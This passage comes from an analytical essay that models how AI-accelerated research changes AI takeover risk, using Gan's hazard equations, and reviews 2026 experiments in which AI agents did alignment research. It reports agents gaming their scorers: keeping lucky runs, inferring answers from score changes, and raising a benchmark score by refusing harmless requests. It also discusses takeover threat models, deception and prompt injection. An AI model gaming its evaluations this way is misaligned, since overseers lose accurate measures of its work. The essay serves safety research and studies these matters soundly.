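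The difference is large at the scale that automation might reach. Suppose labor and experiments start with equal weight, and labor grows a thousandfold while experiments stay fixed. Total research effort then grows about 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, almost doubles if it is one half, and doesn't grow at all if it is zero.

We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they estimated many of the wages. They also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their result for frontier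 experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and report that no data exist on how much AI companies spend on running models to do research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines substitution between research tasks. He distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a chip supplies on those tasks. Automating more tasks without raising efficiency spreads the same chips more thinly. Raising efficiency alone leaves researchers waiting for the tasks that only people can do. In that case, however cheap AI labor becomes, research output cannot exceed

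L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the output of the human researchers without AI and α is the automated share. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is zero, the limit is ten times L, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, taken from an earlier model of AI automation, and the limit is then about 370 times L. He considers values from 0 to 0.83.

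The human-only tasks therefore restrict research much less in Tadepalli's baseline than one might expect. In his simulations, efficiency is the more likely obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration, and was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases. But he leaves out the compute that experiments need. His limit also measures how much work people do, not how long it takes. Moving every researcher to the last tenth of the tasks finishes those tasks ten times sooner only if people can do them in parallel.

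### The overall speed-up

The rule for combining different speed-ups comes from computing, where it is known as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents, with human judgment about unfamiliar problems as the part that does not get faster. For a research project, the overall speed-up is

1 / (share₁/speed₁ + share₂/speed₂ + ...),

where each share is the fraction of the project's original duration that an activity takes up and each speed is how many times faster that activity becomes. The shares have to come from the critical path. An activity that runs in the background while everyone waits for something else doesn't count, however much work it involves.

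As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that thinking and coding take 60 percent of the time and become 50 times as fast, experiments take 30 percent and become three times as fast, and human review takes 10 percent and stays as it is. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is

0.60/50 + 0.30/3 + 0.10 = 0.012 + 0.100 + 0.100 = 0.212.

The project runs 1/0.212 = 4.7 times as fast, so 25 years of sequential research take 5.3 years. If thinking and coding took no time, the project would still run only 5 times as fast, and the research would take 5 years.

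After the speed-up, thinking and coding take less than 6 percent of the time, and experiments and review split the rest evenly. Doubling the speed of thought to 100 times the human pace would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.7 to 4.9. Either doubling the speed of experiments or halving review time would raise it to 6.2. A laboratory in this position should spend any additional money on faster experiments or on making results easier for people to check.

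More thinking could also replace some of the experiments and reviews. Suppose that five times as much thinking let the researchers reach the same result with half as many of each. Thinking would take 6% of the project's original duration, and experiments and reviews would take 5% each, so the project would go 6.25 times as fast. The estimates of σ bear on whether AI researchers can make this trade. If experiments and labor are strong complements, as in the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu, the extra thinking would save few experiments.

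*The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions a more hopeful rule, Gustafson's law, which concerns how much more work people can do in the same time. A laboratory with cheap AI labor may test a hundred variations of an idea instead of one. It learns more from each round, but the round takes as long as before.

The result depends heavily on the kind of research. If experiments took 80 percent of the time, with thinking and review at 10 percent each, the same speeds would make the project 2.7 times faster overall and shorten 25 years to about nine. A theoretical project with 95 percent thinking and 5 percent review would be 14.5 times faster, shortening 25 years to less than two. Soares expects theoretical work to have the longest chains, and it is the research he most fears cannot be hurried. But it may also be the research that fast AI researchers could shorten the most, if they can do it well at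 all.

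## How faster safety research changes a hazard model

If AI researchers shorten a long chain of safety research, the benefit depends on how capable other AI systems have become by the time the results arrive. Gan's model of AI regulation tracks safety knowledge and capability together. It comes from an unreviewed working paper by a single economist. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and he says he checked all of the output himself. The model's numbers come from other people's guesses, so it is better evidence about how the quantities interact than about how large the danger is.

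### The hazard equation

The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An index F measures capability and rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt, the pace of capability growth, gives a hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Gan measures knowledge by its effect, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace.

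At the start of the takeoff period, S is zero and the hazard rate is 0.0047 a month, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. At the end, it would be 5.6 a month if nobody had done any safety research. A company that goes at full speed and does its usual amount of safety research has built up 1.55 units of knowledge by then, which divides the hazard by 4.7, leaving 1.20 a month. If this rate lasted a whole month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent.

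At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and capability passes its halfway mark only in month 15. Because capability rises so late, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

### The knowledge equation

Safety knowledge grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F) × [ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α × e^(βGt)] − d × dF/dt × S.

Everything before the minus sign is new knowledge, and the term after it is old knowledge that stops working as models get stronger. Gan's α, β and σ are unrelated to Trammell and Whitfill's.

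| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| σ(F) | Safety yield: knowledge gained per month at the usual safety share, with models of capability F | 0.086 at every F |
| ψ | Part of that yield that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from studying deployed models | 0.5 |
| s | Share of the company's compute that goes to safety research | 5 percent |
| s₀ | The usual value of s | 5 percent |
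| α | How strongly learning responds to the safety share | 0.5 |
| G | Growth rate of the company's compute | Doubling every 6 months |
| t | Months since the start of the takeoff period | |
| β | How strongly learning responds to the growth of compute | 0 |
| d | How fast knowledge loses value as capability rises | 0 |

In the baseline, the safety share stays at its usual value, so the bracket equals one, and no knowledge is lost. Knowledge therefore grows by 0.086 a month. Since e^(−0.086) is about 0.917, each month of safety research lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent.

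### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The group forecasts AI development and supports slowing AI companies once AI has automated software engineering. In its worked example, outside assessors judge that the takeoff period would last a year and a half at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

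Most other estimates are lower. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast as they can. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for a takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't all cover the same period or the same event. A companion paper that uses the same equations, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also runs the model at 25 percent.

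The safety yield of 8.3 percent a month is based on a further judgment, the AI Futures Project's estimate that risk would fall to around 40 percent if the government capped each company's risk and outside assessors enforced the cap. Gan converts this estimate into a yield by treating the policy as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, capability and compute stand still while safety research continues at its usual rate. The company then follows the full-speed path with an extra year of safety research. Gan then finds the yield that makes the risk 40 percent.

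With a yield of σ, the cumulative hazard is

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + e^(−12σ) × 1.386.

The first term is the hazard from keeping the initial model in use for a year. It is small because that model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn. The second term is the full-speed hazard of 1.386 (a probability of 75 percent), scaled down by what researchers learn during the year. When σ is 0.086, the terms are 0.018 and 0.493. They add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, which gives a probability of 40 percent.

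This conversion attributes a lot to safety research. Under the policy that the AI Futures Project describes, a company would also withdraw models that it caught misbehaving, choose safer designs at extra cost and spend more on monitoring. Some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent would come from those measures, which protect only while they are in place. If research accounted for half of the fall in cumulative hazard, the same calculation would give a yield of 3.3 percent a month. Gan acknowledges in the companion paper that the conversion is a modeling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

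### The same pause with faster learning

The formula for the pause also gives the value of faster research. The next table changes only how fast researchers learn during the pause. The pause still lasts 12 months, and the full-speed path after it is the same. Gan reports the 40 percent figure, and the others follow from the formula.

| Learning speed during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
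|---|---|
| No learning | 76 percent |
| Half the fitted speed | 57 percent |
| Fitted speed | 40 percent |
| Twice the fitted speed | 17 percent |

Researchers who learn twice as fast gain two years' knowledge in one year, which cuts the full-speed hazard to 13 percent of its old value instead of 36 percent. Without learning, the pause is slightly harmful, because the initial model stays in use for an extra year.

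A developer could instead use the extra speed to shorten the pause. A six-month pause at twice the speed leaves a probability of 39.5 percent, slightly better than twelve months at the old speed because the initial model is in use for less time. At ten times the speed, about five weeks would be enough. In this part of the hazard model, research speed and calendar time are almost perfect substitutes.

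### Three ways to learn faster

In Gan's equations, a company can learn faster by giving safety research a larger share of its compute, by using more compute as its supply grows, or by using more capable models as researchers.

Giving safety research a larger share of compute speeds up learning only to a limited extent, because half the yield doesn't depend on dedicated compute and the other half rises only with the square root of the share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by a fifth. To double the speed, the company would have to raise the share ninefold, to 45 percent. Giving safety research all of the company's compute would make learning only 2.74 times as fast and leave none for customers or capability research. Whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on the losses a slowdown would cause.

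The 5 percent starting point is an assumption with some support. Gan's companion paper cites figures from Anthropic, which devoted about 6 percent of its research compute to safety in one week of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending, less than the 45 percent that Gan assumes.

The baseline sets β to zero, so compute affects learning only through the share allocated, and growth in the total contributes nothing. The company's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, as does the amount in a constant 5 percent share, but learning does not speed up as a result. This is a strong assumption for automated research, where more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments. Gan also tests a β of one half, which makes the part of the yield that uses compute double every twelve months.

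More capable models don't speed up safety research in the baseline either, because σ is the same at every level of capability. Over the takeoff period, better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute, and growing compute makes it another 2.8 times as fast. The pace of capability research therefore rises 28-fold, while the pace of safety research doesn't change. Gan also tests a version in which σ triples over the same period.

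The following table compares these possibilities at full speed, with no pause. It keeps the hazard functions fixed, which isolates the effect of the extra knowledge. In his own comparison of safety technologies, Gan instead rescales the hazard in each version so that full speed always gives 75 percent. The baseline and the knowledge total for a tripling yield come from Gan's paper, and the other figures follow from his equations.

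| Change | Knowledge at the end (S) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.55 | 75 percent |
| Safety share of 10 percent, taken from customers | 1.87 | 65 percent |
| Safety share of 45 percent, taken from customers | 3.10 | 32 percent |
| Learning responds to growing compute (β = 0.5) | 2.14 | 59 percent |
| Yield triples as models get abler | 2.13 | 62 percent |
| Yield rises tenfold as models get abler | 3.34 | 41 percent |

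In the hazard model, more capable AI makes capability research ten times as productive. If it did the same for safety research, the probability at full speed would be 41 percent, nearly the same as with a year's pause in the baseline.

The tenfold yield produces more total knowledge than the 45 percent share but leaves a higher probability of catastrophe, because most of that knowledge arrives toward the end, after part of the hazard has passed. A larger share speeds up learning from the first month.

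### Speeding up both kinds of research

AI researchers would probably speed up capability research along with safety research. Suppose capability research runs v times as fast as in the baseline, and safety research r × v times as fast. The relative speed r is one when both speed up equally and below one when safety research speeds up less.

In the baseline, the company reaches capability F after t₀(F) months and has by then built up knowledge S₀(F). On the faster schedule it gets there after t₀(F)/v months. Safety researchers have had only 1/v of the time, but have learned r × v times as fast. Their knowledge when the company reaches capability F is

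(r × v) × S₀(F)/v = r × S₀(F).

The overall speed v cancels out, so how much safety knowledge exists when a model of a given capability appears depends only on the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research. If both become ten times as fast, the company trains each model with the same safety knowledge it would have had without the speedup.

Speed does change how long each model is in use. The company spends 1/v as many months at each level of capability, so state hazard falls to 1/v of its former value. Step hazard stays the same, because the company still makes every step. Since the two are equal in the baseline, the cumulative hazard contributed by each level of capability becomes

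baseline contribution × (1/2 + 1/(2v)) × e^(−(r − 1) × S₀(F)).

The first bracket represents the effect of shorter exposure. The exponential represents the effect of having more or less knowledge than before, and it equals one when r is one. Summing the contributions from all capability levels gives the cumulative hazard in the table. The last two columns give the probability of catastrophe for baseline probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. Gan supplies the two baselines, and the rest follows from his equations.

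| Capability research | Safety research | r | Cumulative hazard (75 percent case) | Probability, from 75 percent | Probability, from 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline speed | Baseline speed | 1 | 1.39 | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 2 times | 2 times | 1 | 1.04 | 65 percent | 19 percent |
| 2 times | Baseline speed | 0.5 | 2.05 | 87 percent | 35 percent |
| Baseline speed | 2 times | 2 | 0.38 | 32 percent | 8 percent |
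| 2 times | 4 times | 2 | 0.28 | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 | 0.76 | 53 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 times | 5 times | 0.5 | 1.51 | 78 percent | 27 percent |

Doubling both speeds lowers the probability from 75 to 65 percent. The whole reduction comes from shorter exposure, since each model is in use for half as long. Further equal increases in speed help less and less. If the takeoff period took no time, state hazard would vanish, but step hazard would remain and the probability would still be 50 percent.

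When only capability research doubles in speed, exposure again falls by half, but the company reaches each level of capability with half the knowledge. It ends with 0.78 units instead of 1.55, which more than doubles the hazard from the last models. The loss of protection outweighs the shorter exposure, and the probability rises to 87 percent.

Doubling safety research alone has the largest effect of the three. By the end of the takeoff period, the extra knowledge cuts the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and the company still takes 18 months. If safety research were ten times as fast and capability research were unchanged, the probability would be under 1 percent. That figure mainly reflects the model's use of the exponential e^(−S), which assumes that safety researchers never run out of equally useful things to discover.

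Safety research can lag a little without making the acceleration harmful. If capability research doubles in speed, the probability stays at 75 percent as long as r is about 0.79, which makes safety research 1.6 times as fast. If capability research becomes ten times as fast, the break-even value of r falls to about 0.56, because a shorter takeoff period removes more state hazard and so offsets a larger gap in knowledge. This tolerance depends entirely on the assumption that state hazard builds up by the month.

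### Months or actions

The month may be the wrong unit for measuring state hazard when models work quickly. An AI system that works twice as fast has twice as many opportunities per month to act against its developers' intentions. If danger builds up with each action, halving the takeoff period while doubling the models' speed leaves total state hazard unchanged.

Doubling both kinds of research would then leave the probability at 75 percent, while doubling capability research alone would raise it to 94 percent. Any lag in safety research would now raise the probability, because the break-even value of r would be one at every speed.

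Some state hazard probably depends on calendar time. People who want to steal or misuse a model work at human speed, so each extra month gives them more opportunity. But the risk of losing control through a model's own behavior, which is the catastrophe Gan has in mind, seems to depend more on how many actions the model takes. The ten-point gain from doubling both is therefore probably too high.

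AI systems that do safety research also add to the number of actions. If doubling the speed of safety research doubled state hazard because more untrustworthy models were working, the 32 percent in the table would become 43 percent, and faster safety research would still be very valuable.

### Danger per step

Gan assumes that step hazard does not depend on speed, but a company in a hurry may test each new model less carefully. If doubling the pace made each step 50 percent more dangerous, the extra step hazard would cancel the gain from shorter exposure, and doubling both kinds of research would again leave the probability at 75 percent.

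The opposite error is possible too. In Gan's equations, capability research depends on compute, which grows with calendar time. Doubling the productivity of capability research therefore shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to 11.2 rather than 9, because the company has less time to accumulate chips. Safety research in the baseline doesn't need the extra chips, so it gets the full doubling. On this reading, doubling the productivity of both gives a probability of 58 percent instead of 65, because safety research has in effect sped up more than capability research.

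Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In one of his variants, a quarter of the full-speed hazard comes after takeoff and fades as safety research continues. Capability has stopped rising by then, so the absolute speed of safety research matters, not just its speed relative to capability research. In this variant, doubling the speed of both gives about 61 percent.

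### Knowledge that does not carry over

The baseline optimistically assumes that what researchers learn from the first model protects equally well against the last. A method for detecting deception in one model may fail on a model that reasons differently, and a stronger model may learn to defeat it. Gan represents this loss of value with the parameter d. When d is 0.69, half of the knowledge gained at the start of the takeoff period has lost its value by the end.

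The loss of safety knowledge depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. The knowledge available at each level of capability is therefore still r times what it would otherwise have been, and doubling both safety and capability research gives the same result as before. But safety research alone becomes less valuable because some of the extra knowledge is lost, and capability research alone becomes less harmful because there was less protection to lose.

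A low safety yield has similar effects. The next table repeats the doubling exercise under different assumptions, with the hazard adjusted each time to keep the baseline probability at 75 percent. Again, the figures follow from Gan's equations but do not appear in his paper.

| Assumption | Both doubled | Capability research alone | Safety research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 65 percent | 87 percent | 32 percent |
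| State hazard builds up per action | 75 percent | 94 percent | 32 percent |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value | 65 percent | 81 percent | 42 percent |
| Safety yield of 3.3 percent a month | 65 percent | 74 percent | 56 percent |

The last row uses the safety yield obtained by attributing half of the fall from 75 to 40 percent to research. Doubling capability research alone then barely changes the probability, because safety research protects so little that losing half of it adds no more risk than the shorter exposure removes. The size of the safety yield can therefore determine whether faster capability research raises or lowers risk in the model.

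Nobody has measured that yield. Doing so would require estimating how much a month of research lowers the chance of an event that has never happened. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users before and after a new training method, but turning that into a change in hazard requires a judgment about how deception leads to loss of control. Gan's 8.3 percent is an indirect judgment of this kind, inferred from an illustrative figure for a different policy.

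A constant yield also conflicts with the views of the AI Futures Project, which supplied the figure. The Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, partly because smarter AI systems can then help with alignment. In Gan's terms, this would mean σ rises with capability. A rising yield can make a later pause more attractive, but later research comes too late to reduce the earlier hazards.

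### Where a critical path would enter

Knowledge in Gan's model accumulates smoothly, and every month of research gives some protection immediately. The equation has no critical path, so it would not describe a long chain of dependent steps that gave no protection until the last one was finished.

Suppose one such chain takes human researchers 30 months, and its result halves every later hazard. This chain is in addition to the usual safety research, and the takeoff period still lasts 18 months. The table shows how the probability depends on serial speed, the rate at which researchers carry out the steps of this chain.

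| Serial speed | Month in which the result arrives | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 30 | 75 percent |
| 2 times | 15 | 58 percent |
| 3 times | 10 | 52 percent |
| 10 times | 3 | 50 percent |

At human speed, the result comes a year too late to protect anyone. Research must run more than 1.67 times as fast to help at all, because at that speed the chain finishes exactly as the takeoff period ends. Doubling human speed delivers the result just before the most dangerous three months and provides most of the possible benefit. A further fivefold increase adds only eight percentage points, because little of the hazard falls in the early months.

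Any increase in speed helps when safety learning is smooth, but when it depends on a chain of sequential steps, the main benefit comes from finishing the chain before the danger peaks. A modest increase in serial speed could then be worth more than a huge increase in the number of researchers. But if capability research also doubled in speed, the takeoff period would end in month nine, six months before a safety result that arrived in month fifteen. To arrive at the same level of capability as before, the chain would have to run at four times human speed and finish in month seven and a half.

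## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

The hazard model takes the speed of safety research as given. Three experiments from 2026 offer some evidence about that speed. In each, AI agents did alignment research with little human help. The most informative is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make small open models behave better.

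### The research cycle

Each run targeted one alignment failure. Four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five research agents worked in parallel. In each cycle, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its top choice as a short paper without results. Another model checked the agent's code against the rules, which forbade using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It posted the score and code to a shared forum and began the next cycle, carrying over only a memory file of what it had tried. A run ended after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stopped improving.

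The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They used three to five benchmarks per failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the benchmarks. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third scores about 32 percent, compared with 55 percent under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

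They also tested whether the trained model had kept its general abilities, using college-level questions, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, because a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to fail. Instruction following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

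Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains largely held up in simulated conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

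### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability test and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

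Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was indirect. The agents constantly saw scores and revised their ideas, while the human researchers submitted theirs in writing and had no chance to do the same. There were only about four human ideas per failure, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. A fairer test would give people the same scoring program and 48 hours.

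The agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on which human results they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Both relied on the same basic idea of training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure.

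The agents' clearest advantage was cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model time, not counting the chip it trained on, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### How the claims changed

Chen, Wen and Kirchner make more careful claims in the arXiv version of their paper than in the first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the abstract, they now call the human proposals "one-shot" methods. They first wrote that the chosen methods preserve general capability, but now write that the methods "largely" do, which better fits the losses in instruction following. They also no longer describe the benchmarks as an "objective" judge in contrast to a fallible human. The main numbers are the same in both versions.

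Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what AI companies would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study, so they don't show that the two models are similarly aligned overall.

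The winning set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's summary describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own alignment procedure. The arXiv version instead compares the set with published procedures for two open models, which used about 125 and 580 times as many examples. The two claims don't conflict, but outsiders can check only the comparison with the open models.

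### How many experiments fit in a day

An agent that only trained models, for half an hour each, could complete at most 48 experiments in sequence per day. Chen and colleagues included only benchmarks that could finish within about 30 minutes, so if scoring each model took as long as training it, the limit would fall to 24.

The agents were slower than this. They proposed 1,601 methods in ten runs of five agents each, or about 32 per agent. If every run lasted the full 48 hours, each agent completed a cycle every hour and a half, or 16 a day. Training took half an hour of each cycle, so agents that could read, think and write instantly would be at most three times as fast. If scoring also takes half an hour, they would be at most 1.5 times as fast.

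If a human researcher completed one such experiment each working day, a chain of 250 would take a year. An agent doing 16 a day would finish it in about 16 days. The human pace is a guess, since nobody in the study measured it.

The cycle is slower on larger models. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two bigger open models. They gave each agent eight chips and scored all ten failures together. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the totals for these runs.

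| Target model | Agents | Length of run | Methods tried | Hours per method for one agent | Methods in sequence per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2 to 7 billion parameters (average run) | 5 | Up to 48 hours | 160 | 1.5 | 16 |
| GLM-4, 32 billion parameters | 12 | 7 days | 341 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 8.9 | 3 |

Harder failures would slow the cycle further. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each experiment took three days, at most about 120 could be run in sequence per year.

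### Diminishing gains

Most of the improvement came early. Across the ten main runs, the best score reached an average of about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method on the third day, and 112 more submissions over the remaining 80 hours produced nothing better.

A higher benchmark score also did not always mean a safer model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and audited the resulting models on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a model trained with a mid-leaderboard method scored 5.4, and one trained with the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The benchmarks may have been too limited to guide further improvement,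 or such small models may be unable to behave much better. Chen and colleagues also suggest that safety may have improved slowly but steadily, with too few measurements to show it.

### Building on results or searching

Diminishing gains do not show whether the agents built on earlier results or just tried many things. Among 160 methods drawn at random, the tenth would have a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth would have a one in a hundred chance. New records would become rarer over time, with about six in all.

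The agents were evidently learning from their results. Their later methods generally scored higher than their earlier ones, whereas random draws would not improve on average. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents also switched to a different type of training partway through, once that type worked better.

Sharing results may also have helped. In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the forum so that the five agents could not see each other's work. The best of the first 150 methods closed 17.1 percent of the gap, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. But they ran each version only once in this test, and repeated runs of the same version have differed by more than 6.2 points. Each agent also kept its own memory file, so the test doesn't show how well agents would do with no feedback.

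The agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. When five agents began with five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

Each method also started from the original model, not from the result of the previous attempt. Anyone who had guessed the winning method at the start could have tested it in the first half hour. Later steps depended on earlier ones only because the agents had to find out what to try, as in the search over training methods described above. The agents ran long sequences of experiments, but we don't know how many of the steps were necessary.

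### The earlier weak-to-strong experiment

Four months earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given agents a single open problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is

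(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 70 percent of the time recovers 0.5 of the gap.

The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one half a billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 for chips and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

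The 0.97 is probably an overestimate of how well the method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep lucky runs, and some worked out correct answers from changes in their score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new problems. The best-scoring idea worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other relied on the strong model's own guesses before training. It worked for mathematics but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse.

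Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they had not found the right way to draw out the model's own judgments. The method, which came from five days of automated work, still needed further research before it was useful on a larger model.

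The critical path, the steps that must happen one after another, limits how much time parallel agents can save. Wen and colleagues leave this out when they write that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Spread over 1,000 agents, the 800 hours in their experiment would come to 48 minutes each, but a single training run could take nearly two hours.

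Human guidance helped in this experiment. Agents that started with different research directions improved faster and finished higher than agents left to choose their own, most of which soon settled on a few approaches. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described proposing directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the work. By August, Chen and colleagues had put even that role in doubt when they found similar results from 30 runs that began with a human idea and 30 that did not. The two studies used different tasks and models, so better agents may not explain the change.

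### Repeated rounds with a fixed test

In both of these experiments, the agents tried many methods on the same starting model. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., October 2026) describes a process in which each round instead starts from the model the previous round produced. Automated attackers first look for prompts that make the current model respond harmfully. An AI agent then helps choose and adjust training methods from a fixed menu, and the process keeps the best model that passes an acceptance test. The next round attacks that model, so the rounds must happen in sequence.

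To pass, a model must resist attacks better than its predecessor and score no more than three percentage points below the original model on following instructions and on answering harmless requests. The process stops when no candidate passes.

Zheng and colleagues applied it to four models and measured the result with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that they had not used in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Attack success before | Attack success after |
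|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100 percent | 27.7 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7 percent | 37.7 percent |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8 percent | 43.4 percent |
| Average | | 86.0 percent | 31.5 percent |

Of the attacks, 56.7 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading commercial and open models tested for comparison. The improvement is large, but it comes from single training runs. Some of the other results, including those on harmless requests, use questions that were also used in selecting the models. Ministral also lost five points on a test of graduate-level science.

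Further improvement may still have been possible when the process stopped early. In the acceptance test for Qwen, the second-round model resisted all 128 requests of one kind and 48 of 50 of another, so a third round could have passed only by blocking at least one of the two remaining attacks. X-Teaming still succeeded 17 percent of the time, which shows that the model had weaknesses the test could not detect.

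### Clear scores and long chains of ideas

In all three experiments, the agents could get an automatic score for each attempt, usually within hours. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn that the results may not apply to open-ended research. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

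Agents made fast progress on whatever people chose to measure, but people had to notice when the measure was wrong. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the top submission scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, partly by refusing harmless requests.

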